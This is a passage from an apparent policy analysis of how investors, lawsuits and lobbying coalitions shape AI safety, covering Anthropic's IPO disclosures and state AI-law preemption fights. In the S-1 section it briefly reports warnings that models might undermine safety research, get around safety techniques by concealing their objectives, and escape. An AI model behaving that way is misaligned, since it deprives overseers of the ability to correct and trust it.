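Some investors object to this type of structure for the opposite reason. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter have written about guardians of a company's mission who can override its investors. Fortune (2026) describes the three companies that have tried it as one failure (Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker), one that "already melted down once" (OpenAI, when its board tried to fire Altman), and Anthropic. Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that Anthropic's PBC status might make some investors discount the stock. But Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each,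 above its estimated range of $70 to $78, so buyers don't seem to have minded much. They paid $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), for roughly 5 percent of the company.

### Shareholder proposals

At most listed companies, shareholders can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, though the board doesn't have to carry it out even if it passes. Several proposals about AI have won substantial support. In February 2024, an AFL-CIO proposal asking Apple to report on how it uses AI and what ethical guidelines it follows won 37.5 percent of the vote. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43 percent that June. At Microsoft, a proposal about AI-generated misinformation received about 21 percent in December 2023, and one about where the company gets its training data received about 36 percent a year later.

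These numbers are high for a first attempt, and boards often respond to a vote above 30 percent. But the proposals asked for reports on misinformation, data and jobs, not loss of control. The two best results also came from companies that use AI more than they build it. In 2024, misinformation proposals at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent, each got less than a fifth of the votes, because the founders of both companies hold shares with extra voting rights. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent would defeat any proposal they opposed.

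Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily now. They used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that they could exclude a proposal, but in November 2025 the staff said it would stop reviewing most such requests for the coming season. A new shareholder must hold at least $25,000 of stock for a year before submitting a proposal. Someone who bought 302 shares of Anthropic in the offering could not submit one before November 2027.

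### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law is the more promising tool, because a company that sells shares must disclose the main risks and can't lie about them. A false statement about safety is fraud on investors if it was important to them, the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and investors lost money because of it. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had assured the public the plane was safe while knowing that a flight control system posed a continuing problem.

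Securities fraud claims can rest on false statements made outside financial documents. SolarWinds had published a statement about its security practices on its website, mainly for customers. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against the company but allowed the claims about that statement to continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, which suggests it is now less willing to pursue such cases, but shareholders can still bring their own. So if Bonta proves that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, the company's investors may have a claim too. The ban on securities fraud covers private share sales as well as public ones.

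The rules for a company's first public offering are stricter still. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue over an important falsehood or omission in the registration statement without showing that the company meant to deceive. The safe harbor that protects established companies' predictions does not cover initial offerings.

About 94 pages of Anthropic's roughly 300-page S-1 filing discuss risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes the main ones. The company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said that misaligned models might undermine its safety research, much of which its models now perform, and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also warned that the whole insurance industry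 might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

On November 10, Anthropic filed a second amendment containing the insurance warning. Two days later, the nonprofits suing five developers quoted the warning in Platkin LLP's complaint. Viscusi's research on juries suggested that lawsuits like this would lead companies to stop publishing their concerns. But a company selling shares can't just stay silent, because its investors could sue over what it left out. Stock market filings are therefore a more dependable source of candid warnings than blog posts or policy papers.

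The filing also disclosed facts that the public might otherwise have learned much later. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that these included an investigative demand from the FTC, uncapped promises to cover some customers' losses, and the rising cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers.

Still, readers may learn little from an accurate warning. Mowshowitz thinks the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment as a routine business problem. He also thinks Anthropic played down how much it would sacrifice for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. And thorough disclosure protects the company, since investors can't easily claim they weren't warned.

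The protection ends when a company describes as a possibility something that has already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let investors sue Alphabet because it had warned of possible privacy failures after finding one at Google+, its social network. Alphabet settled for $350 million. A California developer would be taking a serious risk if it told investors its agents "could" escape when it knew that some already had. By the time Anthropic filed, news reports had described at least two incidents involving its models, so investors would find it hard to say they were misled about those, and any incidents still unknown outside the company are a bigger legal risk for it.

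Investors also need to have lost money, because damages in a suit over the registration statement depend mainly on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. Unless Anthropic's stock falls below its offering price of $83, people who bought it in the offering will have little to recover, however misleading its safety statements turn out to be. They must also sue within three years of the offering.

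### Where investors' interest in safety stops

Shareholders sue over financial losses, so if a company takes a safety risk and profits from it, they usually have no reason to sue. If the risk ends in disaster, they can lose no more than their shares are worth, and other people bear the rest of the harm. Shavell found the same weakness in liability generally, but it is worse here because the people suing would have gained from the risk.

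Most big investors own shares in nearly every large company, so an index fund that owns both an AI developer and the businesses the developer's agents might attack would lose on one holding what it gained on the other. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, made this argument against Meta's directors, saying they should have considered the harm Meta did to the rest of its investors' portfolios. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders only as owners of that company. Directors of a public benefit corporation do have to consider harm to others, but anyone suing over a failure to do so would have to overcome the safe harbor that protects directors.

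Insurers pay for most of these settlements, so they have a reason to demand caution. But the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), found that insurers of directors and officers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Anthropic's rising premiums are therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking its safety practices.

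Investors can also push a company away from safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told its investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Yet *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that by November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. A shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would have to overcome the same safe harbor that protects a reckless board.

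The objection is largely right about shareholders' motives, but their suits can be more useful than it implies. The investors who sued Boeing wanted money, and in the process they uncovered how little its board had discussed safety. Attorneys general and journalists can use records from such suits for other purposes, unless the company keeps them sealed.

A Delaware judge would settle most of this by ruling in a suit alleging that a PBC's board approved a model without learning what the company's own testers had found. If the judge ruled that such a board wasn't "informed" and let the case go ahead, directors at Anthropic and OpenAI would have to make sure that bad test results reached them, and the minutes would show how they responded. If a general briefing were enough, PBC status would help only directors who already wanted to be careful. A shareholder could bring that case against Anthropic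 now over any model it has approved since listing, but plaintiffs suing OpenAI would need to hold $17 billion of its stock.

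## When do mixed coalitions win? What studies of lobbying show

Few outsiders can sue an AI developer themselves, so most have to persuade officials to act, usually alongside groups with different goals. Political scientists have found that a varied coalition often does better than a uniform one of the same size, but the advantage is modest in the largest study of Congress, and on some issues varied coalitions do worse.

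### What researchers have found

In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoff Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, analyzed the positions that interest groups took on more than 4,700 bills in Congress between 2005 and 2014. For each bill, he counted the kinds of interest that supported it and subtracted the kinds that opposed it. Three drug companies count as one kind, but a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group count as three. By this measure the 21st Century Cures Act, a popular medical research law, scored +21, with 26 kinds of interest in favor and 5 against. The first House bill to repeal Obamacare in 2017 scored −15.

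Committee chairs were more likely to take up bills with high scores. Lorenz estimated that the chance of committee action rose by about nine percentage points between a score one standard deviation below average and a score one standard deviation above it, a gap of about 18 kinds of interest. Campaign contributions made no clear difference. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, all else equal, Lorenz wrote in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. A nine-point increase matters because most bills die in committee, but few campaigns could recruit 18 new kinds of ally. Groups may also prefer to join bills that already look likely to pass, which would make variety seem more useful than it is.

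In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) studied groups that can't afford much lobbying, using 1,914 bills on climate-related subjects in the California Assembly from 2001 to 2020 and the letters of support that committees received. They measured variety with an "effective number" of types of group, 1/Σp², where p is each type's share of the letters. If a bill gets six letters from one type of group and one from each of four others, the effective number is 1/(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), or 2.5. It is lower than five because one type sent most of the letters.

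They then combined the effective number with the number of letters from groups that weren't major lobbyists. A bill's predicted chance of getting through committee rose from about 52 percent at a score of 0 to 84 percent at a score of 7. This 32-point gain is much larger than Lorenz's nine points, but part of it comes from having any support at all, since a score of 0 means that nobody wrote. A large number of letters can also make up for a lack of variety. An energy efficiency bill scored 7 with 51 letters from fewer than two effective types, while a bill about small poultry farms needed only 23 letters from about three. A higher score gave no advantage once ten or more major lobbying groups had also written in support, so variety seems to help most when a bill lacks powerful supporters.

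*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) compared how far 122 coalitions got the policies they wanted on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. On issues where many advocates were competing, coalitions that united different types of interest, such as business associations and charities, did significantly better than uniform ones. On issues that drew few advocates, they did worse. Junk argues that politicians fear a backlash if they make a contested decision without broad support, and that strong opposition forces coalition members to stop quarreling. On issues with few advocates, members still have to compromise but get little credit for it.

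Federal agencies, which take public comments on their draft rules, seem to respond differently. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) collected comments that groups had signed together on nearly 350 proposed rules between 2005 and 2015. She measured influence by how much of a comment's language appeared in the final rule. Agencies borrowed significantly more from organizationally diverse coalitions, but she found no such advantage for bipartisan ones. In an interview on a draft of the study, the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she explained that a business such as Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) would be organizationally diverse, and the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association would be bipartisan.

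Dwidar also studied groups that represent women, people of color, Native nations and the poor. In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), she found that joining a coalition did not in itself give these groups more influence on behalf of their most disadvantaged members, but the coalition's organizational diversity and finances did matter. In her interview, though, she said that richer coalitions had no advantage in her broader sample. Perhaps money matters more to groups that start with very little.

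Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) follows the coalitions that lobbied over American welfare reform in the 1990s. She concludes that organizations for poor people gained influence by working with partners unlike themselves, which were often better funded. The book explains how these alliances worked in more detail than studies of large datasets can, but it covers only one area of policy, and groups that had been fighting over welfare for years may not be typical.

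Two other studies look at what a coalition needs besides variety. In *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (2012), David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found that coalitions influenced federal rules when their members agreed on a position and could supply technical information. In *Partners in Advocacy* (2015), Christine Mahoney and Frank Baumgartner drew on hundreds of interviews about 98 issues in Washington and found that policymakers responded more to the overall balance of the two sides than to any single group's resources. Coalitions that included government officials were particularly likely to succeed. In 2004 the same researchers had found no advantage in coalition work as such.

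### Why the findings conflict

Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano's *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* reviewed 80 articles and found contradictory evidence on whether coalitions succeed. One reason is that researchers disagree about what a coalition is. Some, such as Lorenz, count everyone who takes the same side. Others require members to coordinate, and a few require a formal organization. Fifty groups that negotiate a joint letter have to compromise in a way that fifty groups that each happen to support the same bill do not.

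Researchers also mean different things by success. Lorenz measures attention to a bill, which may still die after a chair schedules it. Cohen and colleagues measure whether a bill got out of committee, and Dwidar measures the content of a rule. Junk compares the outcome with what the coalition asked for, which can be misleading. A coalition that gets all of a small request may look more successful than a uniform group that gets half of a much larger one, even if the uniform group changed more.

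Weak groups are also more likely to need allies. Pritoni and colleagues found that 11 of 12 statistical tests supported the idea that weaker groups turn to coalitions, although five of seven tests supported the opposite idea, that stronger groups do. If groups join forces mainly when they expect to lose, coalitions will have a poor record even if each one improves its members' chances. This may explain some of the early negative findings.

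The findings on salience, meaning how much attention an issue gets, are harder to reconcile. Junk found that variety helps on issues with many active advocates, but Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence over agencies when salience was low. The findings may differ because politicians and civil servants need different things. A politician has little to gain from pleasing a broad alliance on a quiet issue, but an official drafting an obscure rule may lack information and welcome usable text from groups that otherwise disagree.

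Even quiet issues call for caution, because a narrow coalition with money can do very well when nobody else lobbies. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office had reviewed. Haeder and Yackee expected lobbying to work best when the groups agreed, and they found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. But changes became more likely when only business groups lobbied, and not when only public interest groups did.

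### What different allies bring

Varied support helps a bill partly by informing committee chairs, who have hundreds of bills and little idea which could pass. Support from different kinds of groups suggests that many other legislators will have a reason to vote for a bill, because each group matters in somebody's district. Lorenz found that the effect was stronger for majority-party bills, which have a realistic chance of passing, and under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy more people. Washington will have divided government again from January 2027.

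Phinney adds that legislators find a varied coalition more credible because it is hard to hold together. If a union and a trade association have both spent months on the same proposal, a legislator can assume they are serious about it. An open letter that takes each group five minutes to sign is much weaker evidence of commitment. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may also put more into a coalition that includes both parties' allies, if they take this as a sign that it will win.

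Coalition members also pool their knowledge and contacts. A small safety nonprofit may know how a model works but have no contacts in a state capitol where a union has had lobbyists for decades. Mahoney and Baumgartner's finding about government partners matters particularly for the indirect route, because an attorney general who joins a campaign brings legal powers that nonprofits lack.

Finally, different allies give officials political cover. Lorenz suggests that the many interests opposed to repealing Obamacare made it easier for wavering senators to vote no. In 1995, for example, anti-abortion and abortion-rights groups both opposed a Republican plan to deny extra benefits to women who had another child while on welfare. Anti-abortion groups feared that it would cause abortions, and abortion-rights groups thought it punished women for having children. A senator could oppose the plan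 without seeming to take a side on abortion, and the Senate voted 66 to 34 to drop it as a national requirement.

### What they cost

The same case shows the limits of such an alliance. The 1996 welfare law left the cap to the states, and more than 20 adopted some form of it. The abortion groups agreed on one amendment and almost nothing else in the law, so they could not jointly ask for a different welfare system.

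Other coalitions trim their demands to grow. In 2019 California passed AB 392, which tightened the rules on when police may use deadly force. More than 200 organizations supported it, including clergy, unions and business groups. Police groups fought the bill until its sponsor accepted amendments. The main police groups then dropped their opposition, and Black Lives Matter withdrew its support. Most of the original supporters could still defend the law, but some of its strongest advocates no longer did.

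Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated where 1,007 bills in Congress stood between the parties' preferred policies, and found that moderate bills advanced further than partisan ones. Broad coalitions probably tend to ask for moderate policies, so when one wins, it is hard to tell how much its diverse membership helped and how much its moderate request did.

The economist Bruce Yandle described a less obvious drawback of mixed coalitions in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they can then sell liquor without competition. The Baptists supply a public argument that the bootleggers could never make themselves. The two groups never have to meet, but the bootleggers care about the details of the law and have money to spend on shaping them.

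A well-known American example is the 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act. Environmental groups wanted cleaner power plants. Eastern mining interests, whose coal was often high in sulfur, wanted to stop utilities from switching to low-sulfur Western coal. The resulting rules in effect required new plants to install expensive equipment called scrubbers whichever coal they burned. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that this cost billions of dollars more than necessary and could make the air worse in places, because it encouraged utilities to keep older plants running.

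*Bootleggers, Baptists, and Televangelists* (2008), by Yandle and three colleagues, later applied the idea to the tobacco settlement. The "televangelists" were the states' lawyers, who made the moral case and also collected the money. The investor Marc Andreessen brought Yandle's terms into the AI debate in 2023, when he cast people worried about AI as Baptists whose fears would help big companies shut out competitors. A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so the comparison doesn't show that a rule is bad. Safety advocates can still use it to test a rule by asking who wrote the details and whether smaller competitors could comply.

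Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith studied responses to public consultations on European AI law in *AI regulation in the European Union* (2024). Every type of group expressed some concern about AI and supported some form of regulation. Businesses worried less than other groups and wanted looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with strong AI industries. Almost anyone can therefore join a coalition for "AI regulation", but the coalition is likely to lose members with each specific requirement it adopts, particularly where the developers are based.

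### How long coalitions last

Lobbying studies usually follow a dispute only until a vote or a final rule. Research on the advocacy coalition framework, Sabatier's theory of long-lasting alliances with shared beliefs, covers longer periods. In *There and Back Again* (2017), Jonathan Pierce and colleagues counted 161 applications of the framework between 2007 and 2014. Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues conclude in a 2018 overview that allies and opponents generally stay the same over the years, though some change sides.

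Coalition members whose interest is mainly financial have an obvious reason to leave. Around 1970, the United Auto Workers supported strict limits on car pollution alongside environmental groups. After the oil crisis and heavy layoffs, the union joined the car companies in asking Congress to relax the limits, mainly because it had changed its view of what they would cost its members rather than its view of clean air. Congress relaxed them in 1977.

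Sabatier began with outside shocks as a cause of major change, and the framework now recognizes three other possible causes: a shock within the dispute, learning over a long period, and a negotiated agreement. None of the four guarantees change. Daniel Nohrstedt's *External Shocks and Policy Change* (2005) examines Sweden after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of March 1979. Within days the Social Democrats, who had favored nuclear power, accepted a referendum on it. Nohrstedt attributes this largely to party leaders who wanted to keep the subject out of that year's election. After the referendum, parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010, but six are still running. The Hugging Face attack could likewise lead to promises that are not kept after the alarm fades.

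Much of the evidence for the four causes comes from case studies like this one. A researcher who starts with a policy change can nearly always find an earlier shock, so these studies are better for explaining a particular change than for predicting the next one.

Research on negotiated agreements is the most useful for lawsuits. Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) argue that opponents settle when they reach a "hurting stalemate", in which both find the present situation unacceptable and neither has anywhere else to take the dispute. OpenAI was in roughly that position in 2025, because it needed the consent of two attorneys general, which no other institution could give. A company that still hopes Congress will preempt state law has less reason to settle with a state.

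### Whether changing venue helps

Advocates' choice of venue is less calculated than the phrase "venue shopping" implies. Sarah Pralle's *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (2003) is about environmental groups that opposed clear-cutting in British Columbia. The provincial government controlled most of the land and was friendly to the timber companies. The groups eventually took their campaign to the companies' customers in Europe and the United States, and some British buyers canceled contracts. In 1998 the province's largest timber company said it would phase out clear-cutting.

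Pralle found that the groups had reached these venues partly by experiment. Their choices depended on what they had learned from earlier failures, but also on their skills and their ideas about what sort of organization they were. Faced with the same problem, litigators tend to think of a lawsuit and organizers of a boycott. A mixed coalition can therefore find venues that none of its members would have tried alone, though its members may disagree about which to use.

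Winning in one venue is often not enough. Gause and Lorenz point out that Congress might create a program and an agency might then do the minimum with it, so groups may have to target several venues to keep what they have won. Their models leave out lobbying in the courts, as does nearly all the research on mixed coalitions. That is a serious gap for anyone using the indirect route, because judges are supposed to ignore how popular each side is.

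Some evidence comes from the Supreme Court, where outside groups file briefs supporting one side. *Quality Over Quantity* (2013), by Janet Box-Steffensmeier, Dino Christenson and Matthew Hitt, covers cases from 1946 to 2001. The side whose supporters were better connected to other groups had an advantage when both sides had about the same number of briefs, but connections hardly mattered when one side had far more. The findings from legislatures probably apply better to attorneys general, because most of them are elected and choose their cases.

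### Five conditions for success

These studies suggest five conditions that an observer could check before knowing how a campaign ends.

| Condition | What to check | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members represent different kinds of interest | The number of kinds of group, instead of the number of signatures | Fairly strong. Lorenz, Cohen and colleagues and Dwidar found it in three different institutions, but groups may be joining likely winners |
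| Many other groups are already contesting the issue | The number of advocates active on both sides | Mixed. Junk found this for national politics in Europe, but Dwidar found the opposite for American agencies |
| An official with power to grant the demand wants it too | Whether the official took a position before the coalition approached | Moderate. Mahoney and Baumgartner support it, but it is hard to tell who recruited whom |
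| Every member asks for the same specific thing | The wording of members' own letters, complaints and press releases | Moderate. Nelson and Yackee support it for federal rules, and there is less evidence elsewhere |
| No member can get what it wants in a separate deal | What each member would accept if it negotiated alone | Weak. It rests on theory and on histories such as that of the auto workers |

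The first and last conditions work against each other. The more a coalition's members differ, the more easily a company can satisfy one of them with a small concession and leave the rest with a smaller alliance. OpenAI, for example, could do this with a deal that covers only teenagers.

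## How have mixed coalitions on AI fared?

The biggest win so far for a mixed coalition on AI came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted against a federal ban on state AI laws. The coalition came close to losing two days earlier, when its most important Republican accepted a separate deal. Other AI campaigns since 2024 have failed, or split and later reunited, and two are waiting for court rulings.

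### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Markup (2025) reported that the ban threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposed ones in California alone. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband grants, so states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get the money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said $42 billion was at stake, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

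The ban's opponents had little in common:

- State officials of both parties wanted to keep their own powers. Senator Blackburn's office, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, counted 37 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who spoke out. Public Citizen counted 40 attorneys general, 260 state legislators and more than 130 advocacy groups.
- Nashville's music industry wanted to save the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law against using AI to copy artists' voices without their consent.
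- Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and other products that children use.
- Conservative populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, distrusted the technology companies, and many Republicans disliked seeing Washington overrule the states.
- Safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted states to remain free to pass laws on extreme risks. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and SB 53 was pending in California.

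The coalition's members could all ask lawmakers to take the ban out of the bill without having to agree on what states should do with the powers they kept.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cared most about musicians and children. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt state laws on both subjects. She also hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* If the exemptions had worked, she would have had what she wanted, and the other opponents would have lost her support.

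The exemptions probably would not have worked. They covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could have argued in court that almost any restriction did. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis that night finding that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted, and advocacy groups got it to Senate leaders the next day. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. Late on June 30 she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell's amendment to remove the ban. Cruz then supported the amendment too, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

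According to PBS, Cruz said afterward that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but the result was closer than the lopsided vote makes it look. Senators who would have voted for the deal on Sunday voted against the ban on Tuesday because nobody wanted to be on the losing side.

Safety groups did much of the organizing, but most of the public argument was about other issues. Blackburn called the vote a win for children, creators and conservatives, and Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children and technology, praised the Senate for doing right by kids and families. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, gave the safety groups much of the credit for changing Blackburn's mind but called the vote a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety.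 It thought a ban aimed only at laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Blackburn's willingness to settle once she thought her own issues were protected supports that view.

### The later attempts to preempt state law

A draft executive order leaked in November 2025 would have set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws. *Silicon Valley Found a Cure for Accountability. It Takes Six Months*, an opinion piece republished by the National Education Policy Center, a university research center, says the White House paused the order after Republican governors, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, objected. On November 24 an industry campaign group announced $10 million in advertising for a uniform national policy. Its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. House leaders also tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual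 defense bill but gave up in early December.

The pause on the order lasted about three weeks. On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the later dispute. Trump also asked his advisers to propose legislation that would override state AI laws but spare child-safety laws, which would have addressed one of Blackburn's main objections in advance.

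Republican governors had delayed the executive order but couldn't stop it. Their coalition was built to win votes, but a Senate majority didn't help because the president could issue the order without one. In March 2026 the White House followed the order with a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC responded to each step by arguing that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law. By late November no court had ruled on the question.

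Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any ruling, with a law that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably weren't the only cause, because Governor Jared Polis had criticized the original law when he signed it. The coalition that got 99 votes in the Senate didn't stop Colorado from gutting the most ambitious of the state laws it was defending.

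The House draft of June 2026, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have frozen state laws for three years. In return, it offered safety advocates mandatory audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Safety advocates were divided. Roll Call quoted a safety group that said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while Transformer headlined its article *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

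Their successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. Section 9(b) would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas are almost exactly what safety advocates had won in California, New York and Illinois. The bill kept generally applicable law, state rules for companies and people who use AI, and protections for minors. Whether or not Obernolte and Trahan planned this, each new attempt to override state laws since July 2025 has protected more of what the other partners wanted, leaving little to override except the frontier safety laws.

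On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. So Transformer's bet still hasn't been properly tested. Unions and consumer groups fought the June draft even though it would have spared most of the laws they rely on, but their objections weren't only about its effect on frontier laws. The House never voted on section 9(b).

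### SB 1047 and SB 53

The two California bills are the best comparison available, because largely the same groups lost on the first in 2024 and won on the second in 2025. They talked openly about catastrophic risk in both campaigns.

SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was worried about catastrophe, while Encode Justice (now Encode AI), a youth group, was concerned with AI's harms generally. Economic Security California Action works on inequality and wanted the public computing cluster that the bill would have created. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1. The actors' union, which had struck over AI the year before, urged Newsom to sign the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading developers. Anthropic said only that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several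 venture capital firms opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group published a report supporting transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and some outside assessment. Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing, to follow the report. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

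The coalition was not noticeably more varied in 2025 than in 2024, when it included film stars and a billionaire and was, if anything, broader. But SB 53 required much less of developers, because Wiener had dropped the shutdown requirement and a provision that let the attorney general sue developers over harms their models caused. Newsom could also cite a report by his own experts, and after the Senate vote he could present California as acting where Congress would not. These changes came together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most, but it is evidence against the idea that recruiting more kinds of ally would have saved SB 1047.

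Within a month of SB 53's signing, the Software & Information Industry Association used the win to argue that Congress should adopt "a unified, national framework", according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

### OpenAI, Common Sense Media and a ballot measure

Common Sense Media's campaign on chatbots is the clearest case of a mixed coalition breaking up. In 2025 the group sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. Its *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* lists more than two dozen supporting organizations, including pediatricians, Tech Oversight California, Encode AI and the lawyers at Tech Justice Law. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October.

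Both sides then prepared measures for the November 2026 ballot. OpenAI's mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense wanted new bans on AI systems that children could use. Under both texts, the measure with more votes would prevail (CalMatters (2026)). An expensive contest would have been risky for both sides, and on January 9, 2026, they announced a joint measure instead. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort on AI safety for young people in the country. The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages and banned advertising aimed at children, but it left out families' right to sue and gave enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

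Common Sense's former allies were angry about both the terms and how it had reached them. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had worked on the same legislation. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he complained that Common Sense and its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated alone with OpenAI. His group and Tech Oversight California wrote to legislators that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly to include emotional distress. Bennett also pointed out that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters had approved it. Steyer defended his approach by saying he would use whatever political tool got children most of what he wanted.

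The measure lasted about a month. On February 12, Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), another children's group, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead and said a broad coalition of organizations and parents had been ready to oppose the measure. In March, EPIC and others were still pressing OpenAI to withdraw it completely. On March 26, in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), Common Sense Media endorsed a bill by the legislators it had bypassed.

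That legislation became SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It passed by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4. According to Senator Padilla's office, it requires chatbot companies to pay for independent audits and send the findings to the attorney general, and it lets families sue over some violations. OpenAI supported the bill and, in its letter to Newsom, welcomed its recognition that "AI is not social media". That distinction was useful to OpenAI, which wanted to avoid the stricter rules California was writing for social media. Newsom signed both the chatbot and social media bills on September 10 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

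Bennett's side won the argument, but Steyer's ballot measure deal with OpenAI may have helped. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the legislators were trying to build on the measure's framework, and OpenAI could hardly oppose age checks and advertising limits that it had just proposed to voters. The deal probably hurt the coalition less than it might have because it needed voters' approval, which gave critics months to attack it before it could take effect. Blackburn's deal would have taken effect as soon as Congress passed the bill.

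### The votes on data centers

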